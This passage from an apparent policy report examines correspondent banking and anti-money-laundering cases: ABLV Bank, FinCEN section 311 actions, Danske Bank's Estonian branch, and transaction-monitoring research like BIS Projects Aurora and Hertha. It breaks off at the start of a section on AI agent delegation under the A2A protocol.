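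The liquidation was still going on in 2026. ABLV Bank (2026) reported assets of €983 million at the end of January and liabilities of €739 million, including €695 million in creditors' claims. The surplus suggests that ABLV was short of cash rather than insolvent when it failed. This evidence is not conclusive, because the liquidators may have recovered more than anyone expected in 2018.

### Trials without a verdict

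In July 2022 Latvian prosecutors sent a case against eight people to court, accusing them of laundering €2.1 billion between May 2010 and February 2018. The defendants include Ernests Bernis, ABLV's co-owner and chief executive, and his deputy, Vadims Reinfelds. Prosecutors also charged the co-manager of a company that supplied shell companies, according to OCCRP's *Latvian Prosecutors Charge Bankers with Laundering 2.1B Euro* (2022).

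The trial began in February 2023, and the defendants have pleaded not guilty, according to The Baltic Times' *Bernis and other former ABLV Bank managers charged with tax evasion* (2024). Prosecutors brought a second case against Bernis, Reinfelds and three others in late 2024. They allege that an organised group secretly sold and maintained offshore companies for ABLV's customers, took in €53 million between 2012 and 2018, and did not declare it for tax.

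Neither case appears to have produced a verdict. Re:Baltica reported that the trials were continuing in the first half of 2026 and that nobody could predict when they would end. Ilze Znotiņa, the former head of Latvia's financial intelligence unit, told its journalists that she did not know whether the prosecutors would succeed.

Outside the trials, the evidence on FinCEN's allegations is mixed. FinCEN says the Latvian authorities reviewed ABLV's records and found support for the claim that the bank's owners and senior managers were complicit in money laundering. But Latvia's anti-corruption bureau said it had found no evidence that ABLV's management was involved in bribery, Jauns.lv reports.

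Latvian courts are also deciding whether to confiscate the customers' money. The authorities froze more than €1 billion at ABLV and opened several hundred criminal cases, and the state had confiscated about a third of that money by November 2025, according to bb.lv's *The court unblocked 80 million euros of a Transnistrian oligarch* (2025). By then the specialised court that hears these cases was refusing confiscation more often than granting it. Higher courts have since overturned several refusals.

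One of the confiscations shows how little a payment message can reveal. Between 2013 and 2017 a former Russian official received about €2.4 million at ABLV from a foreign company. The payment documents described the money as a loan repayment, which would have looked ordinary to a correspondent bank, but investigators found serious inconsistencies in the loan documents. A Riga court eventually upheld the confiscation of the official's property and of a €1.9 million claim on ABLV, according to bb.lv's *Почти 2 миллиона евро и недвижимость* (2026). The case took investigators and the courts more than four years, even though the investigators had the documents and the power to demand more.

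Other customers got their money cleared. In February 2026, almost eight years after ABLV stopped making payments, an appeal court ruled that about €700,000 in one customer's account did not come from crime. Ellex, the law firm that represented the customer, reported the ruling in a note titled *€700,000 Released*.

### FinCEN withdraws the finding

On 27 September 2024 FinCEN withdrew both the finding and the proposed ban. It said that ABLV no longer threatened the American financial system, because the bank had lost its licence and was near the end of a supervised liquidation. It did not say that it had been wrong about ABLV. FinCEN also credited Latvia with reforms, starting with an April 2018 law that prohibited most transactions with shell companies.

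ABLV had lost its licence more than six years earlier. In that time FinCEN neither issued a final rule nor dropped the proposal. No American bank had to send the notices or carry out the screening, so the case is evidence only of what the announcement could do, not of how well those measures would have worked.

### Was the speed worth it?

The announcement had more effect on ABLV in a week than supervisors had achieved in years. Latvia's regulator had fined the bank and reprimanded a board member in May 2016, and Ukraine's central bank had reportedly warned Ukrainian banks about it that August, but ABLV kept operating. Account closures by American banks had not cut off its access to dollars either. The section 311 proposal, by contrast, named ABLV and applied to any respondent that gave it access, whatever licence that respondent held.

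The action against ABLV also changed Latvian policy. "If it had been left to us, we would have done nothing," Znotiņa told Re:Baltica. Non-residents now hold about 9 per cent of deposits in Latvian banks. Everyone the journalists interviewed thought the clean-up had been necessary, including critics of how the government carried it out.

One objection to the measure is that FinCEN relied partly on unpublished information, so ABLV could not answer all of the evidence against it. The bank could submit comments, but it collapsed long before the deadline, and FinCEN never had to defend a final rule. The criminal charges remain unproven. Latvian investigators could not confirm the bribery allegation, and if it was mistaken, no correction came in time to help the bank.

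The action also harmed ABLV's honest customers. FinCEN accepted that the bank might have some legitimate uses, but concluded that the need to protect the American financial system strongly outweighed any harm to them.

Latvia's other banks then became so cautious that almost everyone involved now thinks they went too far. Krišjānis Kariņš, who launched the clean-up as prime minister, told Re:Baltica that his bank later questioned his first salary payment from a new employer and hinted that it might freeze his account. Pēters Putniņš, who headed the regulator in 2018, had wanted a gradual approach that would preserve viable business.

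A slower process could have given launderers time to move their money before anyone froze it, and the rush of withdrawals in February 2018 suggests that some customers did withdraw theirs in time. A judge could have reviewed the secret evidence before publication without alerting the bank, but section 311 does not require this. On the evidence so far, ABLV was a poor candidate for access to dollars, but the procedure would have been just as quick and final for a bank that deserved access.

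### MBaer, 2026

FinCEN used the power again on 26 February 2026, when it made a finding against MBaer Merchant Bank, a Swiss bank founded in 2018, and proposed the fifth special measure. It alleged that MBaer had helped launder Venezuelan and Russian money and had handled more than $50 million connected with Iranian oil smuggling, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's 311 Action Targets Swiss MBaer And High-Risk Financial Crime*. The proposed ban had the same main parts as the one against ABLV and also covered payments that arrived through other foreign banks.

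MBaer's end came even faster. The next day the Swiss regulator, FINMA, announced that it had withdrawn the bank's licence and ordered its liquidation. But FINMA had begun its own enforcement proceedings in 2024 and had found that high-risk clients supplied 98 per cent of the assets MBaer took in, and that the bank had repeatedly ignored its compliance department.

| | ABLV | MBaer |
|---|---|---|
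| FinCEN's proposal | 16 February 2018 | 26 February 2026 |
| Action by the bank's own supervisors beforehand | A fine and a reprimand in 2016 | Enforcement proceedings from 2024 |
| What followed | Stop on payments within days; licence withdrawn after five months | Withdrawal of the licence announced the next day |

MBaer's closure is easier to defend because a supervisor with direct authority over the bank had investigated it and reached its own conclusions. The investigation also makes the effect of FinCEN's proposal harder to measure, since MBaer might have lost its licence without the proposal. ABLV remains the clearer example of an American announcement causing a foreign bank to fail.

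Later in 2026 FinCEN proposed to cut off the United Arab Emirates branches of a third bank, Banque Misr. Those branches still had direct access through three correspondent relationships with American institutions. FinCEN estimated that the bank had processed about $1.8 billion for 103 companies in Iranian "shadow banking" networks between 2024 and 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate Banque Misr UAE*. A final rule would close the three relationships, regardless of what the payment messages contained. To stop indirect payments, FinCEN again expects American banks mainly to add the bank's name to the screening tools they already use.

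## Danske Bank's Estonian branch and its correspondents, 2007 to 2022

The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, usually replied promptly to other banks' questions about its payments, whereas ABLV frequently failed to answer them. The branch's correspondents kept its dollar accounts open for years partly because they believed its answers. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty to defrauding those correspondents.

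Most of what is known comes from two documents. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) gives the findings of an inquiry that Danske's board commissioned. The Danish law firm also advises the bank on other matters and did not call its work fully independent. The other is the statement of facts that Danske accepted as true in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice.

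### The non-resident customers

Danske acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank. A separate team there served "non-resident" customers, mostly companies and people outside Estonia. Their most common places of residence were Russia, the United Kingdom and the British Virgin Islands. The branch had about 10,000 such customers over nine years, but no more than 4,000 at a time.

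Non-residents made up only 2 to 4 per cent of the branch's customers but accounted for about 40 per cent of the value of its payments and, in 2013, 99 per cent of its profits before credit losses.

About €200 billion, mostly in dollars and euros, flowed through the accounts of the Estonian branch's non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. According to the US Department of Justice, about $160 billion in payments for these customers passed through American banks between 2007 and 2016.

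Bruun & Hjejle's investigators examined the 6,200 or so customers with the most warning signs and found nearly all of them suspicious. They expected that a large part of the payments were suspicious too, but could not say how much, or whether any particular payment was laundered money. Finance Magnates' *Deutsche Bank Fined $150M over Relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, Danske* goes further and describes the whole flow as money that "washed through" the branch.

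A few of the customers were unregulated firms that sent money abroad for clients in Russia and nearby countries, and the branch did not know who those clients were. The clients were as many steps removed from the correspondent banks in New York as the importing firm in the earlier example, but the business that dealt with them was not even a bank. In an October 2013 memo on ten of these firms, the branch acknowledged that it did not know who their clients were. An earlier draft included a statement that the arrangement could therefore be used for money laundering, but a member of the branch's management had it removed.

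### What the branch told American banks

The Department of Justice refers to the correspondents only as US Banks 1, 2 and 3. All three required information about the branch's customers and controls. The statement of facts includes these answers:

| Answer | Given to | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| All customers had to meet staff in Estonia to open an account | Bank 1, 2008 | Representatives opened accounts from Russia and other countries |
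| The branch had automatic monitoring against money laundering | Bank 1, 2013; Bank 3, 2013 and 2014 | It had no automatic monitoring system |
| It had no high-risk customers | Bank 3, 2013 | The officer who completed the form had helped write a 2012 memo about the branch's many high-risk customers |
| It had no physical presence in Russia | Bank 3, 2013 | Employees worked from a customer's office in Moscow until 2015 |
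| Danske wanted to concentrate its payments at fewer banks | Bank 3, 2013 | Bank 1 was about to end the relationship |

Bank 3 used its own forms, since the long standard questionnaire did not appear until 2018. It also wanted confirmation that the branch met the standards of Danske's head office. A Danske employee warned colleagues that they could not confirm this. Danske's head of compliance nevertheless wrote in an internal email that the branch met those standards but did not screen incoming payments for sanctions. He reasoned that Bank 3's own filters would reject any forbidden payments that the branch let through, although Bank 3 was itself relying on the branch's checks.

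The branch also gave misleading answers about individual customers. In December 2011 Bank 1 asked about a shell company that appeared to trade with parties under American sanctions, and whether there was anything to add about its affiliates. The relationship manager replied "no", although the company's owner had three other accounts at the branch. Two months later Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending the company's payments. The manager replied that the company no longer had an account. This was true, but the company had closed the account itself, and its owner kept using the other three.

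### Why the charge was fraud

Prosecutors charged Danske with conspiracy to commit bank fraud rather than with breaking the Bank Secrecy Act, the American law that requires banks to have controls against money laundering. Money Laundering News' *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing* presumes that prosecutors doubted whether the Act covered a Danish bank's activities in Estonia. The fraud charge avoided that difficulty because the banks Danske deceived were in New York.

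The charge was based on false statements that mattered to the correspondents' decisions. Danske admitted that it knew the American banks expected honest answers and would not open or keep the accounts without them. The prosecutors therefore did not need to show that any particular customer was a criminal. Danske was a respondent bank held responsible for misleading its correspondents about its controls, whereas the earlier Wachovia and HSBC cases concerned the correspondents' own weak controls.

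This theory covers only respondents that deceive. A bank that had equally poor controls but admitted it would not have committed this fraud, although it would probably have lost its accounts. Saying little did not protect Danske, because the statement of facts treats a shortened answer as misleading too. In December 2014 Bank 3 asked about the branch's latest regulatory examination. Staff drafted a detailed reply that revealed severe deficiencies, and a compliance executive shortened it so that the problems seemed minor and already solved. He had received a damning report from the Estonian supervisor that month and did not mention it.

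Danske agreed to forfeit $2.06 billion. About $1.2 billion of this went to the United States as criminal forfeiture and $672 million went to the Danish authorities (Palma and Milne, 2022, *Danske Bank to pay $2bn penalty for defrauding US banks*). Most of the rest was a civil penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had accused Danske of misleading investors about the same controls. A judge approved the plea agreement in January 2023 (Bloomberg Law, 2023, *Danske Bank Forfeits $2 Billion After Pleading Guilty to Fraud*).

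### Which correspondents left

The press has named two of the correspondents. *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* (Berthelsen, 2020) reports that JPMorgan Chase stopped giving the branch access to dollars in 2013, while Deutsche Bank continued for another two years. These dates match those of Bank 1 and Bank 2 in the plea agreement, although the agreement does not confirm the names. The table is based on the assumption that the match is right.

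| Correspondent | Signals it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan (Bank 1) | Many alerts; shell companies; intermediaries with unknown clients; a high share of customers from outside Estonia | Agreed in August 2013 that the account would close within 90 days |
| Deutsche Bank (Bank 2) | Warnings of money laundering; its own highest risk rating for the branch | Stayed until 2015 |
| Bank 3, not named | Suspicious payments by shell companies, which it raised in May 2015 | Opened an account in October 2013; was still processing payments when Danske closed the non-resident business in January 2016 |

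JPMorgan may have left partly because of regulatory pressure, not only because it was more perceptive. Berthelsen reports that JPMorgan's main regulator faulted its due diligence in early 2013 and ordered it to improve its controls. The bank then reviewed hundreds of clients and dropped many of them. The evidence made Danske's branch a strong candidate to be dropped, but JPMorgan also had an unusually good reason to look for such clients that year.

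Bank 1 let the branch close its account voluntarily because it wanted to keep its relationship with the rest of Danske. By then, Danske had approached Bank 3, but it never told Bank 3 about Bank 1's concerns. A relationship manager at Bank 3 later said that this information would have been important. The new account at Bank 3 carried about $3.8 billion for non-resident customers.

In May 2015 an officer at Bank 3 told Danske to stop sending payments for shell companies through the account. Danske did nothing for three months. When Bank 2 withdrew, Danske moved Bank 2's share of the non-resident payments to Bank 3, knowing that this contradicted the request. More than $200 million then passed through Bank 3 in the last months of the business.

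### New York's order against Deutsche Bank

In July 2020 the New York State Department of Financial Services penalised Deutsche Bank for continuing with such clients. The order also covered the bank's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and with FBME, a bank registered in Tanzania and based in Cyprus. A single $150 million penalty covered all three matters, so no specific share can be attributed to Danske or FBME. MLex's *Deutsche Bank's Epstein, Danske settlement flashy for regulator, relatively cheap for bank* (2020) called the Epstein and correspondent banking matters "essentially unrelated" and noted that the regulator had praised the bank's cooperation.

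The legal reasoning was the same for all three. New York requires banks to have systems reasonably designed to identify and report suspicious activity (Willkie, *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators*, 2020). Linda Lacewell, who headed the department, said Deutsche Bank had failed to monitor customers that it "itself deemed to be high risk" (Axios, *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein*, 2020). The department alleged that Deutsche Bank was on notice that both Danske's branch and FBME were engaged in money laundering, and had given both its highest risk rating (Constantine Cannon, 2020).

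FBME is the clearer example of what happened to the alerts. Deutsche Bank had rated it high-risk by 2005, and in some years its systems flagged FBME's transactions more than twice a week. Deutsche Bank sometimes reprimanded FBME and demanded more information about its clients, but kept the account. In all, it processed about $618 billion for FBME. JPMorgan had ended its relationship with FBME in 2009, frustrated that FBME did not fully explain certain transactions. Deutsche Bank stayed until 2014, when the US Treasury named FBME a "primary money laundering concern" under the power it later used against ABLV. FBME disputed the Treasury's allegations.

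Deutsche Bank admitted deficiencies in its oversight of both banks but said it had found no intentional effort to help unlawful activity. As in the Wachovia and Bancrédito cases, the complaint concerned warning signs the correspondent already had.

If Deutsche Bank was Bank 2, one authority penalised it over Danske and another treated it as Danske's victim. These positions are compatible, since a bank can receive false assurances and also ignore its own alerts. But the statement of facts gives detailed examples of false answers only to Banks 1 and 3, so it is hard to judge how much Danske's assurances, rather than Deutsche Bank's own choice, kept the account open.

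### How false answers lasted for years

Bank 1 was receiving false answers by September 2008. When it ended the relationship five years later, it still believed that the branch's monitoring was automatic. The executive in charge of the relationship said that if he had known the truth, he would have gone straight to his boss to "pull the plug". Such statements deserve some caution, because the banks benefit from appearing deceived, and Bank 1 had already tolerated a great deal by 2013.

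During the same 2008 visit, branch employees told Bank 1 that they had no automatic monitoring, and that when Bank 1 asked about a suspicious client, they advised the client to split its business among two or three companies to escape Bank 1's attention. Bank 1 objected in writing. Compliance managers from Danske's head office then said in a call that separate companies made a client's business more "transparent", and that the branch would have monitoring software by the end of 2009. Bank 1 accepted this explanation. Three months before the call, Danske had abandoned its plan to move the branch to the group's computer system.

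The correspondent visited, asked questions, followed up and went to head office, as the guidance recommends. But head office was not an independent source. The branch had its own computer system and kept many of its records in Estonian or Russian, and until early 2014 head office mostly repeated what the branch said. Danish supervisors had the same trouble. When they asked about the Estonian business in 2007, Danske told them it had no problems with money laundering risks, according to the Danish FSA, the country's financial supervisor.

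The supervisors and auditors who found the failures had read the customer files. Estonia's supervisor criticised the branch in 2007 and informed its Danish counterpart of its findings five times between then and 2014, according to Eesti Pank, Estonia's central bank. When Danske sent auditors from outside the branch in early 2014, they confirmed within days that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient documents. Audits could also miss the failures, as in November 2012, when Danske's internal auditors gave the branch's money laundering controls their top rating. Branch employees had carried out almost all of the earlier audits.

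### What the payments revealed

Correspondents noticed that something was wrong. Bank 1 rated the branch high-risk because of its non-resident business and the number of alerts, and it reported many of the payments as suspicious. Bank 3 spotted shell companies within two years and saw suspicious payments increase after Danske redirected Bank 2's traffic.

The correspondent banks might have found more suspicious customers. Of those identified in Bruun & Hjejle's inquiry, about 3,500 stood out mainly because they shared addresses or other details with many others. Another 1,700 had moved sums that did not match the revenue in their public accounts. Payment messages normally contain a name and address, so a correspondent could have looked for both patterns. It would have found fewer cases than the investigators, who had the branch's full records in every currency and specialist software to search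 them.

The correspondents could not identify the owners or prove a crime from the payments, and noticing the payments did not lead quickly to action. Bank 1 closed the account five years after it first recorded concerns. Deutsche Bank had enough evidence to give the branch its worst rating but remained a correspondent. In this case, the correspondents' decisions differed more than the warnings they had.

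### What the whistleblower knew

On 27 December 2013 a senior employee of the branch emailed a member of Danske's executive board and other staff. The whistleblower reported that a British customer had filed false accounts with Companies House, the UK's company register. Other British customers had moved millions of dollars through the branch while declaring no income or holdings. A correspondent could also have checked the register, if it had known which of the thousands of names to look up.

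A correspondent bank could not have seen how the branch responded, because payment messages would not show it. According to the whistleblower, an employee had helped the customer replace its false company accounts with new ones that were also false, and the branch had knowingly kept the customer. In September 2013 the branch decided to close the bank accounts of this customer and others in the same group, partly because it knew too little about who owned the companies. The whistleblower could see that these companies belonged together and that colleagues understood there was a problem, which payment messages would not show either.

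The auditors who followed up heard something similar from a branch employee, who said the files did not identify the real owners because naming them could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. The omissions were therefore deliberate, although a correspondent might have put them down to poor record-keeping.

In May 2014, Danske hired an outside firm to investigate, then cancelled the contract after two executives objected. It did not tell the American banks about the whistleblower's report while the accounts were open. Between 2014 and 2016, about $40 billion more passed through the United States for the non-resident customers.

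## Watching payment flows instead of knowing customers, to 2026

Danske's correspondents saw suspicious payments years before they learned that the Estonian branch's answers were false. Even if a respondent falsifies a payment's details before sending it, the correspondent can still see how much money moved through the respondent's account and when. In transaction monitoring, the correspondent uses this record to establish the account's normal pattern, looks for departures from it, and asks about those it cannot explain.

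### From an expected pattern to a decision

Monitoring starts with a profile of the respondent. FATF wants the correspondent to find out which types of customer will use the account, how many payments to expect and for how much, and which of this business the respondent itself considers high-risk. Suppose the regional bank in the earlier example tells its New York correspondent to expect 10,000 payments a month worth $400 million, mostly from local importers to American suppliers. The correspondent then takes these steps:

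1. Its software compares the payments with the profile. A fixed rule might flag any month in which the total exceeds $500 million. A statistical model might compare the regional bank with its own past and with similar banks, and flag several small changes that would not break any single rule.
2. An analyst reviews the alert, using the bank's files, earlier alerts and public information. If there is an ordinary explanation, the analyst closes the alert.
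3. If there is none, the correspondent sends the regional bank a request for information.
4. The correspondent judges the answer. It may close the alert, file a suspicious activity report, restrict the account or end the relationship.

FATF advises correspondents to consider a respondent's record, especially any questions it has failed to answer, when they decide how closely to watch it. For riskier respondents, FATF suggests monitoring payments in real time.

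A correspondent must end a relationship if it cannot manage the risk, but FATF wants it to consider milder measures first. It can refuse a single transaction or withdraw one product while the respondent corrects the problem. It should tell the respondent's senior managers what has to change and, depending on the concern, consider giving them time to find another correspondent. For example, if the New York bank distrusts only one nested bank, it could refuse that bank's payments and keep the respondent's account open for everyone else.

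### Questions about customer "X"

FATF's guidance includes sample questions about a respondent's customer, whom it calls "X". Besides asking how long X has been a customer, who owns it, where its money comes from, what goods it is trading and why it made the payment, a correspondent might ask:

- whether the respondent considers X high-risk;
- what X uses the account for, and whether it is still open;
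- who X's parent company is;
- whether X's past transactions fit what the respondent knows about X;
- how X is connected with the other party, and whether it has links with third parties;
- where X or the third party is located, if the respondent can say.

In a nested payment, X is another bank, and the regional bank has to ask it about the importing firm.

The correspondent can also use the answer to check other payments. FATF recommends that it then review its systems so that they detect similar transactions. If the firm turns out to be a front company, for example, the correspondent can search for other payments from the same address.

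A request can also warn a dishonest respondent that a customer has attracted attention. The respondent might then tell the customer to use a different company, as employees of Danske's Estonian branch did. A correspondent that suspects the respondent itself may learn more by watching the account longer before asking.

### Signs of an undisclosed nested bank

Unexpected countries or volumes, unfamiliar bank names and new currencies can point to a nested bank that the respondent has not disclosed, but each may have an innocent explanation.

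| Sign | How nesting could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar bank's name or code on the originator's side of the message | That bank's customers are using the account | The respondent has bought or renamed a subsidiary |
| Sudden growth in the number or value of payments | The respondent has begun to sell access to another bank | A large company has become a customer |
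| Payments from a new country | A nested bank operates there | An existing customer has opened an office there |
| Payments in a new currency | A nested bank needs that currency | A customer has found a new supplier |

The unfamiliar name or code is the most direct evidence. The correspondent can list every bank that appears on the originator's side of a respondent's messages, remove those it already knows, and sort the rest by number of payments. If the local bank's code appears 300 times in a month, the regional bank will find it hard to explain the payments as an isolated error.

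Names are harder to search than codes because the same institution may appear under several spellings. Schoinas, Guinard and colleagues (2025), of the consultancy Ankura, explain in *Normalisation of SWIFT Message Counterparties with Feature Extraction and Clustering* that natural language models are unsuitable for grouping these variants. Such models need longer texts to extract grammar or a topic, and a payment message may contain only a name and address. Schoinas and colleagues instead group entries with similar features.

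If the respondent replaces the nested bank's name with its own, the correspondent has to rely on the other signs. A new nested bank with many customers would probably change the volume of payments noticeably, but a small one might not.

### Why most alerts are false

Monitoring is difficult mainly because illicit payments are rare. Suppose a correspondent processes one million payments, of which 0.1 per cent are illicit. Its detector catches 80 per cent of the illicit payments and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the legitimate ones.

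| | Payments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,780 | 979,220 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 alerts, or 3.8 per cent, would identify illicit payments, and the detector would still miss another 200. These figures are assumptions, but the result is realistic. *Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops and tests technology for central banks, cites reports that as many as 95 per cent of alerts are false in many banks' systems.

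If each alert takes half an hour to review, 20,780 alerts take 10,390 hours. A bank that received the million payments in one month would need 80 analysts, each reviewing alerts for 130 hours. At Wachovia's volume of six million wires a month, this detector would have produced about 125,000 alerts, enough work for 480 analysts.

The bank cannot solve this by forwarding every alert to its respondents, because 96 per cent of its questions would concern legitimate payments, and the respondents would have to hire people to answer them. It could cap the number of alerts, as Wachovia did, but would miss more illicit payments.

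The most useful way to improve a detector is to make it flag fewer legitimate payments. If it caught every illicit payment but still flagged 2 per cent of legitimate ones, only 4.8 per cent of alerts would be correct. If it caught 80 per cent of illicit payments, as before, but flagged only 1 per cent of legitimate ones, 7.4 per cent of alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct at that 80 per cent catch rate, it could flag only about 8 in every 10,000 legitimate payments.

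A second model can sort the alerts before an analyst sees them. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes an earlier study in which such a model removed more than a third of the false alerts from a rule-based system and kept 98.8 per cent of the true ones. In the example, the analysts would review about 14,100 alerts instead of 20,780, but only 5.6 per cent of the remaining alerts would be true.

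### Project Aurora: several banks and countries

Launderers often spread their transactions over several banks, so no single bank sees the whole scheme. One account may pay many others ("fan-out"), many may pay one ("fan-in"), or the money may return to where it started. Van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu (2026) note in *Tide* that these patterns are hard to detect when a bank analyses transactions in isolation.

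The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) tested whether a wider view helps. It generated two months of artificial payments between 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, through 29 financial institutions, and then added laundering schemes. In some, money spread through several layers of accounts and came back together at the end. In others, launderers broke cash into deposits small enough to avoid reporting rules, a method called "smurfing".

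The researchers compared fixed rules with machine learning models, which learn patterns from examples. They also varied how much data each model was given, from one institution's payments to those of all six countries. The best model was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as individual payments. With data from all six countries, it found about 80 per cent of the launderers.

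Privacy law might prevent banks from pooling this information, so the researchers also tested ways to protect it. They had hoped to use a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, but the encrypted transactions took up too much memory, so they encrypted only identifying details and added random noise to the rest. Another method, federated learning, lets institutions or countries train a shared model without exchanging their payment data.

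| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alerts compared with one bank using rules |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, fixed rules | Up to 25% | – |
| One bank, machine learning | More than twice as many as with rules | About 40% fewer |
| Protected data pooled within each country | About 60% | Almost 80% fewer |
| Pooled within each country, with a model shared between countries | About 70% | More than 75% fewer |
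| Protected data pooled across countries | About 75% | About 80% fewer |

The Hub reports that the last arrangement found three times as many launderers as a single bank using rules. But a single bank could achieve roughly half of that improvement by replacing its rules with machine learning, without sharing anything.

The artificial data also made the task easier. Every payment had complete information in the same format, no scheme lasted more than 14 days, and the researchers assumed that laundering patterns stayed the same over time. Real payment messages have missing fields and inconsistent names, so detection rates would probably be lower.

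The BIS Innovation Hub called for large trials with real data. In July 2025, its web page for *Project Aurora* still invited case studies of real use and gave no results from the second phase.

### Project Hertha: the view from a payment system

Hertha, a joint project with the Bank of England, had more modest results in 2025. It tested whether the operator of a national payment system, which sees payments between all participating banks, could help those banks find criminals' accounts.

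The data were again artificial but much more extensive, with 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The researchers added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, involving about 1 per cent of the accounts. The banks could see everything about their own customers' accounts, including cash and other payment methods. The operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two parties.

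Each model flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of accounts. The table shows the share of illicit accounts it found.

| | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks using the operator's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the operator's help, banks found 12 per cent more illicit accounts overall and 26 per cent more of the illicit accounts in new types of scheme. The gain was greatest for complex schemes involving many accounts at different banks. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the overall improvement "material, but small".

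Hertha is better evidence of what a wider view adds than Aurora's headline threefold gain, because the banks and the operator in Hertha used equivalent machine learning models. Aurora's figure came from comparing advanced models with simple rules. But Hertha covered only one country, so it could not test the cross-border view that worked best in Aurora.

The Hertha researchers also measured how the number of alerts affected the share that were correct. When the operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95 per cent of the alerts were correct. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51 per cent of the illicit ones, only 27 per cent were correct. In both cases, the share of correct alerts would be lower if illicit accounts were rarer than 1 in 100.

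Neither project tested whether a model could find a nested bank. Hertha also left out business accounts, so its data contained no payments like the importing firm's $40,000.

### Research on payment networks

Academic researchers have the same difficulty obtaining realistic data. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reviews the field and compares a wide range of methods on two public data sets, neither of which records real payments between correspondent banks. One, Elliptic, contains Bitcoin transactions, and the other contains artificial bank payments generated by IBM.

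*Anomaly detection in cross-country money transfer temporal networks* (2023) applies its method to 80 million real payments that one bank handled over fifteen months, mostly within SEPA, Europe's system for euro payments. Some were payments that the bank passed on for other institutions' customers. The data include a code and country for the bank at each end over the whole period, but customers' account numbers for only three months. Similarly, a correspondent often knows more about the banks in a chain than about their customers.

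High scores in such research need careful reading, because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how common crime is in the data. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* cites a model whose alerts were correct 89.3 per cent of the time on several fraud and financial crime data sets, which would be a remarkable result for a working bank. The detector in the earlier example was right in only 3.8 per cent of its alerts, but it would be right in 82 per cent if a tenth of the payments in the data were illicit.

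### Few confirmed cases, and criminals who adapt

Hertha tested two kinds of model on the payment system's data. Supervised models, which learned from labelled examples of illicit accounts, found 39 per cent of the illicit accounts. Models that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6 per cent, and between 92 and 95 per cent of their alerts were false, because most unusual behaviour is legal.

Real banks have few confirmed examples of money laundering. They can train a model on their past suspicious activity reports, but some of the customers reported may be innocent. Courts confirm some cases, often too late to help. Eight years after ABLV collapsed, Latvian judges were still deciding whether particular customers' money came from crime. A bank's records also contain illicit payments that nobody noticed, and a model trained to treat these as legitimate will learn to ignore similar ones.

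Project Hertha suggests that banks report the outcome of each investigation to the payment system's operator, so that the operator can retrain the model. A correspondent would find this harder, since it often has only the respondent's answer to judge whether an alert was true. If a dishonest respondent explains a payment away, the correspondent may record a true alert as false and train its model on that mistake.

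Criminals also change their methods. In Hertha, banks working alone were much worse at detecting new types of scheme than familiar ones. Real launderers might be harder to catch than the artificial ones, because they can send test payments and see which prompt questions.

Launderers can also divide their money among correspondents. Suppose someone splits $1 million into 200 payments of $5,000 and spreads them evenly over banks that use five correspondents. Each correspondent sees 40 payments totaling $200,000, perhaps from several respondents and under different names. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (Deprez, 2025) presents a network method for finding such schemes, but a correspondent can apply it only to the payments it sees.

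The correspondents could combine their data, but encrypting it would not necessarily satisfy privacy law. Anyone with the key can link an encrypted record back to a person, so the law may still treat it as personal data. The BIS Innovation Hub also says it is unclear who would be liable for the data and the analysis. Banks would also have to avoid tipping off suspects, which becomes harder as more institutions learn about an investigation.

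### What payment records cannot show

A correspondent can learn a good deal about a respondent from its payments. The New York bank can see whether the regional bank's business has grown as expected, which countries the payments come from, and whether unfamiliar banks have begun to appear. It does not need a file on every importer to do this.

The payments reveal much less about any one customer. Suppose two firms each pay the same supplier $40,000 for machine parts every three months. One uses the parts in its factory, and the other belongs to fraudsters who resell them to launder stolen money. The two firms' payment records could be identical, in which case a model using only those records could not distinguish them.

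Records from outside the payment system might reveal the difference. The BIS Innovation Hub lists invoices, shipping records and price indices among the evidence investigators need when criminals use trade to launder money. A bank may need ownership or tax records to detect the private use of a company's account. The New York correspondent can ask for such documents once a payment attracts its attention, but neither firm's payments would give it a reason to ask.

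## What an agent can learn about who is behind a task, 2025 to 2026

A cross-border payment message has a field for the person who ordered the payment, but a task that one AI agent passes to another usually has no field for the principal, the person or organisation at the start of the chain. The company that runs the receiving agent may still need to know who the principal is, because the same task can be routine work for one principal and part of a crime for another.

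### How the Agent2Agent protocol hands over a task

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 as a common language for agents from different companies. The Linux Foundation now governs it through its Agentic AI Foundation. One of the official software kits reached version 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification froze, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026).

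The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agent or application that sends a request the client, and the agent that receives it the server. They work together as follows:

1. The server publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its identity, its skills, its address and how a client must log in.
2. The client reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data.
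3. The server answers at once or opens a task with its own ID, whose progress the client can follow.
4. The server returns the results, such as a document or an image.

A server can hand part of the work to another agent, and then becomes that agent's client. Repeated handoffs produce a delegation chain.

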